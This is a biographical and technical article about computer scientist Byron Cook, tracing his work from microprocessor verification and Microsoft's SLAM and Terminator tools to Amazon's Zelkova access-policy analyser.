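# Byron Cook: from program verification research to automated reasoning at Amazon Web Services

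## Early career: from hardware proofs to Windows drivers

Byron Cook is a computer scientist who builds software that proves facts about hardware and other software. He is a vice president and distinguished scientist at Amazon, where he founded the Automated Reasoning Group in its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). He is also a professor at University College London (UCL) and, since October 2024, a part-time program manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to his official DARPA biography, *Byron Cook*, his best-known work is Terminator, a tool that tries to prove that a program will always finish. He took up that problem after about eight years working on microprocessor designs and Windows device drivers.

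### Testing, proof and undecidability

Programmers test a program by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, which is too many to test. Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a system has a stated property in every case. In an interview with AWS, Cook illustrated the idea with Euclid's proof of Pythagoras's theorem, which covers all right-angled triangles, not just those someone has measured. In automated reasoning, a computer searches for such proofs and checks them. Each proof shows only that the system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A vault door that never opens meets the specification "the door never opens without the code", so a system can meet its specification and still be useless.

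SAT solvers do much of the searching. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. For example, "a or b, and not a" is true when a is false and b is true, but no assignment makes "a and not a" true. In verification, an engineer writes a formula that describes the system misbehaving. If no assignment makes the formula true, the system cannot misbehave. An SMT solver extends the method to formulas about numbers, text strings and other data, so it can determine that "x < y and y < x" is never true. Cook told Software Engineering Daily in 2026 that SAT solvers surpassed people long ago and handle formulas with millions of variables, but that asking them a question required real expertise in logic.

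Program properties are of two kinds, safety and liveness, which need different proofs. A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that a program never acquires a lock it already holds. Any violation shows up in some finite run of the program. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. Cook's example, in Redgate's interview *Dr Byron Cook*, is that whenever a program calls Acquire it will eventually call Release. No finite run can refute this, because the program might still call Release later. The standard example of a liveness property is termination, which means that a program always finishes.

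Termination is also the standard example of an undecidable question, one for which no single method always stops with the right answer, as Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and stop when it finds one. Determining whether that program stops would settle the conjecture. Redgate reports Cook's explanation that any method will sometimes fail, and that a tool that may answer "fail" is consistent with Turing's result. The usefulness of such a tool depends on how often it fails on the programs people care about, which has to be measured.

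### Microprocessors at the Oregon Graduate Institute

Cook earned a bachelor's degree from Evergreen State College in 1995, then did doctoral research at the Oregon Graduate Institute (OGI), which later became part of Oregon Health and Science University. His adviser was John Launchbury, a specialist in functional programming, a style in which programs consist of mathematical functions. The earliest entry in DBLP's bibliography of his work is a 1997 paper with Launchbury on a programming technique. By 1998 the two were working on processors.

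*Microprocessor Specification in Hawk* (Matthews, Cook and Launchbury, 1998) presents a language for describing a processor design precisely enough that a computer can run the description. Hawk is a library in Haskell, a functional programming language. It represents a wire as a signal, which is a sequence of values, one per clock tick, and a circuit as a function from signals to signals.

Their small teaching processor shows why such designs were error-prone. In a pipelined processor, one instruction fetches its inputs while the instruction before it is still computing. If the later instruction needs the earlier one's result, it reads an out-of-date value unless "bypass" circuitry forwards the new one. The control logic that decides when to forward took nearly as much code as the flow of data, and mistakes in it were hard to spot. Hawk addressed this problem with transactions, records that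 each travel through the pipeline with an instruction and hold its operation, its registers and any of their values the processor has computed so far. Matthews and colleagues used two pages of Hawk to describe the integer part, including pipeline hazards, of the DLX, a processor design widely used in research.

The 1998 work specified and simulated processors but did not prove them correct. Launchbury's group then took up the proofs. In *Formal Verification of Explicitly Parallel Microprocessors* (1999), Cook, Launchbury and colleagues turned to instruction sets such as Intel's IA-64, in which the programmer or compiler marks the instructions that may run in parallel. They argued that these markings make a processor more complicated but also provide structure that a proof can use. In *Algebraic Specification and Verification of Processor Microarchitectures* (2000), Matthews worked out equations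 for simplifying a pipeline step by step without changing its behaviour, and checked many of them with a theorem prover.

Cook's dissertation, *Structuring instruction-sets with higher-order functions*, dates from January 2005, well after he had joined Microsoft. It compares the programmer's view of a machine, in which each instruction has a simple effect on registers and memory, with the pipelined design that engineers build for speed. Verifying the processor means proving that the pipelined design always behaves as the simpler description says it should.

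Cook uses transformers, functions that take the description of an entire machine and return the description of a machine with one more feature. The transformer *prd* adds predication, which lets an instruction take effect only if a condition attached to it holds. Another, *cnc*, adds parallel execution. Applying *prd* before *cnc* puts conditions on single instructions, while the reverse order puts them on whole blocks of instructions.

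This approach makes it possible to prove the design correct without reasoning about the combined machine. If the simple pipeline *pipe* correctly implements the simple machine *risc*, written (*pipe*, *risc*) ∈ SIM, and *prd* turns any correct pair into another correct pair, then (*prd pipe*, *prd risc*) ∈ SIM. The second condition takes little extra work to prove, because it follows from the type of *prd* alone by a theorem called parametricity. A function that has to work uniformly on every machine cannot depend on a machine's internals, so it cannot treat the design differently from its specification. The result also holds for a rewritten *prd*, provided that its type stays as general.

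Real designs are less tidy. A fast predicated pipeline is not simply *prd* applied to *pipe*, because some of its optimisations involve both predication and pipelining. Cook therefore divided the proof into two parts, showing that the fast design is equivalent to *prd* applied to *pipe* and that this simpler design is correct. This produced eight proof obligations, several of which he only sketched or left to techniques that others had already applied to similar properties. He acknowledged in the dissertation that getting a design into the required form is the difficult part, that he had not shown the decomposition to be better than giving the whole problem to an automatic tool, and that the method deals only with safety properties.

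### Intel and Prover Technology

While still a student, Cook spent six months as an intern at Intel's Strategic CAD Labs in Oregon. He told Redgate that this was around 1996, just after the Pentium division bug, but elsewhere he has dated the internship to 1997. The bug, a hardware fault that became public in 1994, made some chips return slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. It was easy to miss in testing because only rare pairs of numbers triggered it.

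Cook researched programming languages at Intel, where he first encountered automatic verification tools. Intel used a language called FL, in which a true-or-false value could represent a whole logical formula. FL stored the formula as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that gives the formula's value for every combination of inputs, so a program could in effect compute on all inputs at once. Engineers could also spread verification jobs across idle computers at Intel sites around the world. Cook said that when he left Intel, he felt "dropped into the dark ages".

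In 2000 he joined Prover Technology, a Stockholm company that sold verification tools, where he worked on algorithms for SAT solvers while continuing his doctorate part-time. With Gunnar Andersson, Per Bjesse and Ziyad Hanna he published a 2002 conference paper on combining several proof strategies to solve problems in hardware design, and a journal version in 2003. SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even when finding them may take far longer. P versus NP is the question of whether all these problems can also be solved quickly. Cook told AWS that between 2000 and 2006 he built tools that made NP feel equal to P in certain limited circumstances. In other words, the solvers could still be slow on some formulas, but those that came from microprocessors, flight control software and railway signalling were often manageable,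 though he gave no figures for how often.

He also told AWS that he first took industrial work during his doctorate because he needed the money, and only later came to see working close to engineering problems as an advantage. In May 2002 he decided to leave Prover, and in August he joined Microsoft to work on SLAM.

### How SLAM checks a driver

A device driver is software that connects an operating system to hardware such as a keyboard or a network card. Most Windows drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so an error in a driver can crash the whole machine. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) cites an earlier finding that bugs in kernel-level drivers caused 85 per cent of crashes in Windows XP.

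Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani had started SLAM at Microsoft Research in early 2000 to check whether programs written in C follow the rules for using an external interface. Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004) explain why drivers suited SLAM in their history of the project, *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*. Most drivers have fewer than 100,000 lines of code, and the rules depend mainly on the order of a driver's calls to the kernel and little on its data. Specifications usually take a lot of work to write, but a team could write a driver rule once and check it against every driver that uses the interface.

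Consider the rule that a driver must alternate acquiring and releasing a lock. SLAM represents it as a small machine with two states, locked and unlocked, that signals an error if the driver acquires a lock it holds or releases one it does not. The driver in the 2006 paper's example works, in outline, like this:

```
repeat
    acquire the lock
    old := count
    if a request is waiting
        release the lock
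        handle the request
        count := count + 1
until count = old
release the lock
```

The code is correct. If a request was waiting, the driver has released the lock and changed the count, so it repeats the loop and can safely acquire the lock again. If no request was waiting, the driver still holds the lock and the count has not changed, so it leaves the loop and releases the lock.

SLAM first replaces the driver with a "Boolean program", which has the same loops and branches but only true/false variables. It starts with one variable, which records whether the driver holds the lock. The tests on requests and counts have no bearing on that, so SLAM replaces each with an arbitrary choice that can go either way. The simplified program can do everything the real driver can do and more, so simplifying it has not hidden any errors.

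A second component explores every state of the Boolean program and finds an error in which the driver acquires the lock, skips the request, repeats the loop and acquires the lock again. SLAM then checks whether the original code can follow this path. On that path the driver sets *old* equal to *count* and never changes *count* afterwards, so the loop must end and the path is impossible. The contradiction reveals the missing fact, "count differs from old".

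SLAM adds this as a second true/false variable and rebuilds the Boolean program. Copying the count makes the new variable false, adding one to the count turns it from false to true, and the loop repeats only while it is true. This time the search finds no way to reach the error, which proves that the driver obeys the rule. If the path had been possible in the original code, SLAM would have shown it to the programmer as a bug, line by line.

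Researchers call the procedure counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Tracking one fact about a 100,000-line driver gives only around 200,000 states to explore, though each further fact can double the number. Undecidability limits the procedure in two ways. The theorem prover that tests a path may fail to determine whether the path is possible, in which case the tool shows it to the programmer anyway. The tool may also keep adding facts forever, so it needs a time limit.

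### From research prototype to Static Driver Verifier

SLAM found its first real bug, in a floppy disk driver, in March 2001. A year later, only a few experts could use it productively. Turning it into a product, Static Driver Verifier (SDV), required many more rules and a model of the Windows kernel for the driver to run against. The team deliberately made this model hostile, so a typical simulated kernel call may succeed or fail, and SDV follows both outcomes, including failures that are hard to trigger in testing.

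The Windows division hired Cook and Vladimir Levin, who had come from Bell Labs, into a new Driver Quality Team, and gave them offices in Microsoft Research as well. The slides of Cook's 2004 talk, *Static Driver Verifier*, list his post as software design engineer. When the two arrived, SLAM had run on only about twenty drivers. According to the history by Ball and colleagues, Cook found that the engine handled certain kinds of rules badly, and he and Levin rewrote several faulty or poorly understood modules and eventually took over large parts of the code from Ball and Rajamani. Cook also spent weeks persuading the Windows division to assign a tester. In April 2003, when opinion in Windows was divided over whether the project had succeeded, he helped arrange the review at which a vice-president approved its plans.

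His main technical contribution was the theorem prover Zapato. SLAM needed a prover both to build its Boolean programs and to test error paths, but the one it had relied on, Simplify, had a licence that did not allow Microsoft to release it with SLAM. Cook wrote Zapato with Ball, Lintao Zhang and Shuvendu Lahiri, who was then a graduate student. Zhang supplied a SAT solver. By autumn 2003, Zapato had replaced Simplify with no loss of performance. Cook counts it among the ancestors of Z3, a Microsoft SMT solver. He later used solvers of this kind in his cloud security work.

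That November the team took SDV to a conference for outside driver developers. They reported that almost everyone who tried it on their own code found at least one bug. At the start of 2004, six people in Windows, including Cook, were working on SDV full-time.

### The 2006 driver trial

Ball, Cook and colleagues presented the fullest published test of SDV at the EuroSys conference in 2006. They ran the tool on 126 drivers for the established Windows driver interface, ranging from 48 to 130,000 lines of code, and on 20 sample drivers for a newer interface. The older drivers were a demanding sample because they had been in use for years, Windows experts had reviewed them, and the source code of 26 had been public for over five years.

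| | Established interface | Newer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 126 | 20 |
| Rules | over 60 | over 40 |
| Defects reported | 206 | 18 |
| Reports investigated | 65 | 18 |
| Real errors | 53 | 12 |
| False or unconfirmed | 12 | 6 |

Across the older and newer drivers, 65 of the 83 reports that the team investigated were real, or 78 per cent. The team's standard for releasing the tool allowed one false report in four, which SDV met on the older drivers but not on the newer ones. The verdicts deserve some trust because the team reviewed them with the developers responsible for the drivers. However, the team investigated only 65 of the 206 reports on the older drivers, and the paper does not explain how the team chose them, so the rate may be different for the rest.

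One of the bugs the method found had been missed by code review and extensive testing. It was in the Windows driver for the parallel port, a printer connection, which Microsoft distributed as a sample for others to learn from. The driver could mark the same request as complete twice, and by the second time the kernel might have reused the request's memory. This could happen only if a user disconnected the port, for example by lifting a laptop out of its docking station, while the system was closing the device.

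The paper also reports that, on the 26 open sample drivers, SDV ran 1,664 checks, each testing one driver against one rule, and proved that the driver obeyed the rule in 93 per cent of them. That figure overstates the engine's ability, because in 885 checks the driver's code had no route to the error, which left almost nothing to prove. Of the rest, SDV proved 661, roughly 85 per cent, and 64 checks hit the time limit of about 33 minutes. (The published categories add up to four more checks than the total, too few to change these results meaningfully.) Half of the checks that finished took 17 seconds or less.

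The trial cannot show how many bugs SDV missed, because there was no independent list of the errors in these drivers to compare against. Twenty of the rules caught only defects that the team had planted. The paper describes a tool able to find every violation of its rules, but its discussion of limitations substantially qualifies that claim. SDV assumed that a driver never writes to memory through a stray pointer. It analysed one thread at a time, although drivers run alongside other threads, and it treated numbers as unlimited in size, so it could miss overflow errors. A driver that passed every rule might still fail to do its job, because the rules covered only how it interacted with the kernel. No one measured whether computers crashed less often after developers fixed the bugs, although reducing crashes was the reason for the project.

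The engine kept improving, and Ball, Bounimova and colleagues reported a false alarm rate under 4 per cent in *SLAM2* (2010). Amani, Ryzhyk and colleagues argued in *Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (2011) that better tools would not be enough, because the way operating systems structure their drivers makes some errors impossible to rule out by static checking. In their view, the structure itself had to change. Microsoft used SDV on the drivers it shipped with Windows, but has since withdrawn it. Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts* lists the tool as unsupported and absent from the driver kit for Windows 24H2, and its *SDV Deprecation Announcement* names CodeQL as the main replacement. Developers use CodeQL to search code for faults much as they would query a database.

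SDV also could not check liveness. It could show that a driver never completes a request twice, but not that the driver ever completes it. Cook had left the Windows group in July 2004 for Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, England, and by the time the trial was published he was working on liveness checking with Terminator.

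## Proving that programs terminate at Microsoft Research Cambridge

Cook has given two accounts of how he came to work on termination. In the one he gave Redgate, his new computer kept hanging just after he moved to Cambridge in July 2004. After more than a week he traced the fault to a network driver. Windows calls a driver's dispatch routines to handle events, and in rare cases one of this driver's routines never returned. While working on SLAM, which checked only safety properties, Cook had decided that such faults were not important.

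In 2026 Cook told Software Engineering Daily that, while working with the Windows kernel team, he shared a car with a kernel developer who kept using the word "eventually" to describe how the kernel should behave, saying that if one thing happens, another should eventually happen. Cook realised that such statements are essentially questions about termination. The two stories are compatible, and an entry in his online log from the time suggests that his interest predates the move. In spring 2004, still in the United States, he was about to leave for a meeting called "Beyond Safety" at the invitation of Andreas Podelski, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken.

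Podelski and his colleague Andrey Rybalchenko had a theory of termination but no practical tool. They asked Cook to join them because he had experience with SLAM and some ideas for building on it. He visited them in October 2004, and the following March the three spent a weekend in Paris cafés, working out termination proofs on paper.

### What Turing's result rules out

People often told Cook that Turing had already proved the problem impossible. The usual proof assumes that some tool always stops with the right answer, then constructs a program that runs the tool on the program's own code. The program loops forever if the tool answers "terminates" and stops if the tool answers "runs forever". Either answer is wrong, so the tool cannot exist.

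Allowing a third answer, "don't know", removes the contradiction because nothing the program does next can make that answer wrong. Cook told Redgate that the train from London to Cambridge sometimes fails, but that this does not make it impossible to get to Cambridge.

### Covering every sequence of steps

Turing also proposed the classic method of proving termination, in 1949. It uses a ranking function, which in its simplest form gives every state of the program a whole number, zero or above. (A state consists of the values of the variables and the current position in the code.) If every step lowers the number, the program must stop. Checking a ranking function is usually easy, but finding one for a whole program is hard, even for a loop as short as this:

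```
while x > 0 and y > 0
    either   x := x - 1  and  y := any whole number
    or       y := y - 1
```

The loop always finishes, but no ranking function of this simple form can prove it. A state with rank 10 can have at most ten steps left. But if x is 2, the first branch can set y to 1,000, and the second branch can then run a thousand times. Whatever rank that state has, the first branch can set y to a larger number. A more complex ranking can compare x first and y only when x is unchanged, but a tool then has to find the right order of comparison.

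Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Transition Invariants* (2004), showed how to replace the single ranking function with several simpler arguments. Let R be the set of pairs (s, t) such that the program can reach state s and go from s to t in one step. Let R⁺ be the corresponding set for one or more steps. Their theorem is that the program terminates if and only if there are finitely many relations T₁, …, Tₙ such that

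R⁺ ⊆ T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ

and each Tᵢ is well-founded. A relation is well-founded if it allows no infinite chain, that is, no endless sequence of states in which each state and the next form a pair in the relation.

Two relations are enough for the loop above. T₁ contains the pairs of states in which x starts positive and ends lower, and T₂ does the same for y. Both are well-founded, because a whole number cannot keep falling and stay positive. Over any sequence of one or more passes through the loop, x ends lower if the first branch ran at least once, because nothing raises x. If only the second branch ran, y ends lower. Every pair in R⁺ is therefore in T₁ or T₂, so the loop terminates, and the proof needs no single measure combining x and y.

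The general case is less obvious, because a union of well-founded relations can itself contain an infinite chain. The proof uses a theorem by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. Suppose that the relations cover R⁺ but the program runs forever, through states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. For every i < j, the pair (sᵢ, sⱼ) is in at least one of the relations, and one such relation can serve as the pair's colour. There are only finitely many colours, so by Ramsey's theorem some infinite subsequence of the states has the same colour for all its pairs. If that colour is Tₖ, the subsequence is an infinite chain in Tₖ, which is impossible because Tₖ is well-founded. Conversely, if the program terminates, R⁺ is itself well-founded and can serve as the only relation.

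The relations have to cover R⁺, not just the single steps in R. Suppose one branch of a loop lowers x and raises y, while the other raises x and lowers y. Every step lowers x or y, so T₁ and T₂ cover all the single steps. But the program can alternate between (2, 2) and (1, 3) forever. Checking R⁺ exposes the problem because two steps together lead from (2, 2) back to (2, 2), which lowers neither variable.

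A proof of this kind shows that a program stops but does not directly give a limit on how long it takes. Steila and Yokoyama (2015), in *Reverse mathematical bounds for the Termination Theorem*, say such limits are difficult to extract because the proof relies on Ramsey's theorem.

### Guess, check and refine

The theorem makes the relations easier to find but harder to check, because the check must cover sequences of every length. SLAM's way of simplifying programs does not help directly. *Terminator* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2006) explains that reducing a program with infinitely many states to a finite graph almost always introduces a loop, even if the real program terminates.

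Terminator, the tool the three built, turns the check into a safety property that a checker like SLAM can try to prove. It adds code that saves a copy of the program's variables on an arbitrary visit to the top of a loop. On each later visit, the added code tests whether the saved and current values form a pair in one of the relations found so far. The safety property is that this test never fails. Because the copy may come from any visit, a proof covers sequences of every length.

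On the loop above, the search could go as follows:

1. Terminator starts with no relations, so the check fails and returns a path that the relations do not cover, such as one pass through the second branch.
2. A separate tool treats that path as a small program that repeats the same statements, and finds that y is a ranking function for it. Terminator adds T₂.
3. The check fails again, this time on a pass through the first branch, where y may rise. The ranking function for this path is x, so Terminator adds T₁.
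4. The check succeeds, which proves that the loop terminates.

An unnecessary relation does not invalidate the proof as long as it is well-founded, so the tool can tolerate poor guesses. If it finds no ranking function for a path, it reports the path as a possible bug, showing how the program enters the loop and which steps might repeat forever. The search can also run forever, adding one relation after another.

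### The driver experiments

Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko reported the main test of Terminator in *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, which they presented at the PLDI conference in 2006. They connected the tool to Static Driver Verifier (SDV) and ran it on the 23 standard Windows drivers that Microsoft used to test SDV. Each driver had between five and ten dispatch routines, and the tool had to prove that all of them return.

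| | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of drivers | 1,000 to 35,000 lines |
| Time per driver | 5 seconds to 44 hours (median about 4 minutes) |
| Confirmed bugs | 8, in 7 drivers |
| False alarms | 65, in 15 drivers |
| Drivers with no reports | 7 |

One of the bugs was in a driver for serial ports. A loop requested one byte at a time from a second driver and kept a count of the bytes received, stopping when the count reached the total requested. If the second driver reported success but returned zero bytes, the count did not change and the loop could run forever. The computer's serial devices might then stop responding, and the repeated requests could slow or crash other software. The path Terminator reported was 2,531 steps long.

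Developers in the Windows kernel team confirmed all eight bugs that the tool found in production code. Only 8 of its 73 reports (11 per cent) were real, compared with 78 per cent of the reports that the SDV team investigated in its own trial. Most of the false alarms came from loops that walk through linked lists, and others came from operations on individual bits, which the checker modelled only roughly. According to Cook and colleagues, a driver's developer could easily recognise most of these false alarms, but they did not test this.

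Twenty of the drivers took 70 minutes or less, and the other three took between 32 and 44 hours. One of those three had only 5,500 lines, so size alone does not explain the delay. Almost all the time went on checking the relations rather than finding them.

For the seven drivers with no reports, the tool proved that every dispatch routine returns. Five of these drivers had 2,500 lines or fewer. The proofs depend on SDV's simulated kernel and treat numbers as unlimited in size. On a real machine, a 32-bit counter can overflow and start again from a low value, which may keep a loop running that would otherwise stop.

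### From termination to liveness

The 2004 theory also covers other liveness properties. To prove that a driver always releases a lock after acquiring it, a tool can run a monitor alongside the driver. The monitor starts waiting at an arbitrary Acquire and stops at the next Release. The property fails only if the monitor can wait forever, so the tool has to prove that every wait ends.

Some of these proofs need a fairness assumption. For example, a program made of two processes might finish only if the operating system eventually gives each a turn. Podelski and Rybalchenko ignored infinite runs that break this assumption.

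Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, with Alexey Gotsman and Moshe Vardi, presented a liveness tool for C programs at the POPL conference in January 2007. Users wrote properties in an extended version of SDV's rule language. The tool automatically proved liveness properties of Windows drivers and found several previously unknown bugs. It could therefore check whether a driver ever completes a request, a question SDV had left open.

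*Branching-time reasoning for programs* (Cook, Koskinen and Vardi, 2011) then addressed properties of a program's possible futures, for example that it can always still reach a state in which it shuts down. The paper encoded these properties as problems that existing program analysis tools could solve.

### Linked lists, SLAyer and later provers

In a linked list, each item holds the memory address of the next. A loop that goes through the list finishes if the list has an end, but runs forever if the last item points back to an earlier one. Usually no variable records how many items remain, so Terminator had no number to use as a ranking function. In the driver experiments, the team avoided this problem for the kernel's own queues and stacks by having the simulated kernel record their sizes, but this did not help with lists that a driver handled directly.

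The general solution is shape analysis, which determines what structure a pointer leads to, such as a list with no cycles. A tool can then track the list's length and use it as a ranking function. On a train to London in November 2005, Cook had an idea for proving that loops that rearrange such structures terminate. He developed it with Josh Berdine, Dino Distefano and Peter O'Hearn into a prototype called Mutant, which they described in a 2006 paper. Shape analysis then became the basis of a larger project, SLAyer, a tool for proving properties of programs that rely heavily on linked structures.

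The announcement of Cook's 2007 QCon talk, *Halting problem, no problem!*, promised a "post-halting-problem era". He was more cautious with Redgate, saying he would not release Terminator to the Windows organisation until shape analysis was ready, because without it the tool would "fail a lot in the field". More than half of his technical papers by then concerned shape analysis. In 2011 the best shape analysis tool still handled only lists and trees, in fairly simple programs of under 30,000 lines.

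Other provers have since overtaken Terminator. Cook told AWS in 2019 that many entrants in an annual international competition were "much better". One weakness of designs like Terminator's, according to Brockschmidt, Cook and Fuhs (2013), is that their two main parts share too little information. The tool that finds ranking functions receives only one path, without its context, and the safety checker has no information about which paths the prover has already dealt with. Both therefore make choices that slow the whole proof.

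*Termination Analysis without the Tears* (2021) describes Terminator as widely applicable but with weak guarantees about its behaviour, and contrasts it with methods that offer strong guarantees for a narrow class of loops.

### BioModelAnalyzer

Cook also applied termination proving to biology. Terminator was the basis of BioModelAnalyzer, a tool for studying how genes and proteins regulate one another. He told AWS that leukaemia is a "termination bug" in the regulation of blood cells, comparable to a device driver stuck in an infinite loop.

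A model in BioModelAnalyzer is a network in which each gene or protein has a few possible levels of activity, and rules determine how the levels affect one another. One question is whether the network settles into a stable state from every starting point. This question is decidable because the number of states is finite, whereas termination is undecidable for programs in general. But there may be too many states to check one by one. Fifty proteins with three levels each give 3⁵⁰ states, or about 7 × 10²³. Cook told Software Engineering Daily that biologists' networks tend to have a similar shape and size, which made it possible to build a tool that answers about 95 per cent of the time.

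In 2015 Ryan Chuang and colleagues, including Cook, published a model of chronic myeloid leukaemia in the journal *Scientific Reports*. They used BioModelAnalyzer to combine findings from 160 publications into a network of 54 nodes and 104 interactions, then looked for combinations of drug targets. The model suggested new combinations and an unexplored sensitivity to interleukin-3, a protein that stimulates the growth of blood cells. Experiments would still have to show whether any treatment based on these predictions works. Cook has said that several pharmaceutical companies use BioModelAnalyzer, but did not name them.

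### Academic posts and the Needham Award

While at Microsoft, Cook held university posts. According to his log, he accepted an associate faculty position at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden in July 2005 and was a visiting professor at Queen Mary, University of London, by March 2006. He had joined University College London by 2012, when a journal paper by Cook, Koskinen and Vardi listed him at both UCL and Microsoft Research. He kept the UCL post after moving to Amazon.

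In 2009 he won the British Computer Society's Roger Needham Award, named after the founding director of Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory. According to Redgate, he won it for his work on termination. He gave the prize lecture, "Proving that programs eventually do something good", at the Royal Academy of Engineering in London.

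## Building the Automated Reasoning Group at Amazon Web Services

After ten years at Microsoft Research Cambridge, Cook felt that he had "written all the research papers". He told Software Engineering Daily that he wanted his work to have a larger effect, so he talked to several possible employers and chose AWS. One biography dates the move to December 2014 and another account to 2015. He reported directly to Stephen Schmidt, the head of AWS security.

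Cook was already an AWS customer, having run BioModelAnalyzer on its rented computers. About five years before that project, he had demonstrated a driver-proving tool to executives, who asked whether 5,000 machines would help him prove more. He told AWS in 2019 that he had declined because managing them would have taken too much work. An AWS customer could rent 5,000 machines in five minutes.

Cook suspects that AWS saw him as a cheap bet because he was only one person and would leave if the work came to nothing. High Scalability's *How do you explain the unreasonable effectiveness of cloud security?*, a summary of one of his talks, describes his aim as a formal methods revolution in cloud security. Someone at Amazon advised him not to talk about such large aims and to build a "moonshot ladder" instead, delivering something every three to six months that was useful even to people who knew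 nothing of the larger plan. Cook called Amazon a "show me" place, where people believe in something once they have seen it.

To choose the first projects, Cook talked to staff, read internal documents and listed the top twenty security concerns, including close calls. He picked the four or five where his earlier work seemed most likely to help, then hired a few friends. The projects dealt with access policies, virtual networks, low-level code for cryptography and virtualization, and protocols for keeping secrets across many machines. Cook thought one success would justify the effort. By his account, they all succeeded, and he was the bottleneck for two or three years. He also said that work the team could not divide into small steps made little progress until the team had built trust by delivering other work.

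Cook called the team the Automated Reasoning Group because he wanted to automate all the reasoning in formal verification. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* dates its launch to 2016, when the group held its first demonstration day for AWS Security. By October 2018 the team had more than twenty people, according to AdaCore's *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* (2018).

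### Formal methods at AWS before Cook

AWS engineers were already using formal methods when Cook founded the group. They had used formal specification and model checking since 2011, as Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014) explain in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*. They mostly used TLA+, a language for describing a system's design as a set of states and permitted steps. A model checker explores the states the design can reach and checks whether any of them breaks a rule.

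In the 2015 magazine version, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, Newcombe and colleagues say that subtle bugs survived design reviews, code reviews and stress tests, partly because people misjudge the odds of "extremely rare" combinations of events in a system that handles millions of requests per second. Brooker (2014), one of the engineers, also valued writing precise descriptions because it forces the author to think more clearly.

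Code can have bugs even when its design is correct, and someone has to write a TLA+ description of each new design. Cook's group also used TLA+, but added proofs about running code and checks that customers could use without knowing formal logic.

### Zelkova: comparing access policies

Terminator was built for an undecidable problem. The group's most widely used tools work on narrower problems that a solver can, in principle, always settle. Cook looked for applications where a tool would rarely fail.

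Access policies are such a niche. A policy is a list of rules about who may do what to which resource. AWS's policy language has no loops. It can compare numbers but not add them, and it cannot measure the length of a piece of text. *One Click Formal Methods* argues that cloud systems are also worth building tools for because they come with accurate, computer-readable descriptions that millions of customers share. For Static Driver Verifier, by contrast, the team had to write its own model of the Windows kernel.

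The group's policy tool is Zelkova. John Backes, Pauline Bolignano, Neha Rungta, Cook and five others built it and described it in 2018. Their paper, *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, compares two policies for a folder of course files, which look like this in simplified form:

```
Policy X
    allow  students   to read  cs240/Exam.pdf
    allow  assistants to read  cs240/Exam.pdf and cs240/Answer.pdf

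Policy Y
    allow  anyone     to read  cs240/*
    deny   students   to read  cs240/Answer.pdf
```

AWS grants a request if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it. Zelkova turns each policy into a formula about the person *p*, the action *a* and the resource *r*, which is true exactly when the policy grants the request:

X: a = read ∧ ((p = students ∧ r = Exam) ∨ (p = assistants ∧ (r = Exam ∨ r = Answer)))

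Y: a = read ∧ r matches cs240/* ∧ ¬(p = students ∧ r = Answer)

To check whether X is more permissive than Y, Zelkova uses an SMT solver to look for a request that X allows and Y forbids, which would make X ∧ ¬Y true. Every file in X is in the cs240 folder, so Y could forbid such a request only by its rule against students reading the answers. X doesn't allow students to read the answers either, so no such request exists, which proves that X is no more permissive than Y.

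The reverse question, Y ∧ ¬X, has many solutions. For example, a stranger can read the answers because Y denies access only to students. Whoever wrote Y probably meant to protect the answers but made them public.

Users can state a security requirement in the same language. Suppose a university wants people to read these files only from its own network. An administrator writes a boundary policy that allows reading only from that network and allows every other action from anywhere. If the real policy is no more permissive than the boundary, it meets the requirement.

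Simple text searches can miss what a policy means. Backes and colleagues give two policies for a message queue that let anyone send messages if a condition is met. The first requires the message's source to be a particular topic. In the second, a prefix changes the condition to "if the request names a source, it must be that topic". A request that names no source meets this condition, so the queue is open to anyone. Zelkova can tell the two policies apart, but a search for wildcards cannot, because both contain the same wildcard for "anyone".

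Zelkova's problem is decidable, but wildcards make it PSPACE-complete. A modest amount of memory is enough to solve such a problem, but every known method can be extremely slow in the worst case. Two standard solvers, Z3 and CVC4, could not determine whether any text matches the pattern ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b. None does, because the second pattern matches everything the first does. The team therefore wrote an extension of Z3 for such patterns. Zelkova runs all three solvers at once and takes the first answer. In a sample of one million policy questions, it answered 99 per cent within 160 milliseconds. If the solvers run out of time, it returns "unknown".

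### IAM Access Analyzer and S3 Block Public Access

Using Zelkova required writing down what a policy should allow, which few customers have the skill or time to do. IAM Access Analyzer, a service built on Zelkova, removes this step. It finds what is true of a policy, and the customer then indicates which of those facts are intended, as SoS-VO's *Access Control Verification for Everyone* explains.

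Consider a policy with three rules. It allows requests from network A or B, allows requests from organisation 2, and denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. The tool collects the names in the policy and divides all possible requests into cases: network A, B or any other, combined with organisation 1, 2 or any other. It asks Zelkova about these cases, splitting them only as finely as necessary, and reports three findings. Access is open to:

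- network A
- organisation 2
- organisation 1 when it uses network B

The list includes everyone who has access. It slightly overstates organisation 2's access, because the policy blocks that organisation on network B. The designers accepted this because exceptions would have made the findings harder to read.

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps customers' files in "buckets". When a customer changes a bucket's policy, S3 Block Public Access uses Zelkova to check whether the new policy makes the bucket public. A policy counts as public if it grants access to anyone outside a limited set of trusted accounts, networks or users. IP addresses complicate this definition, according to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), because treating each address as a separate trusted entity can make a policy look public.

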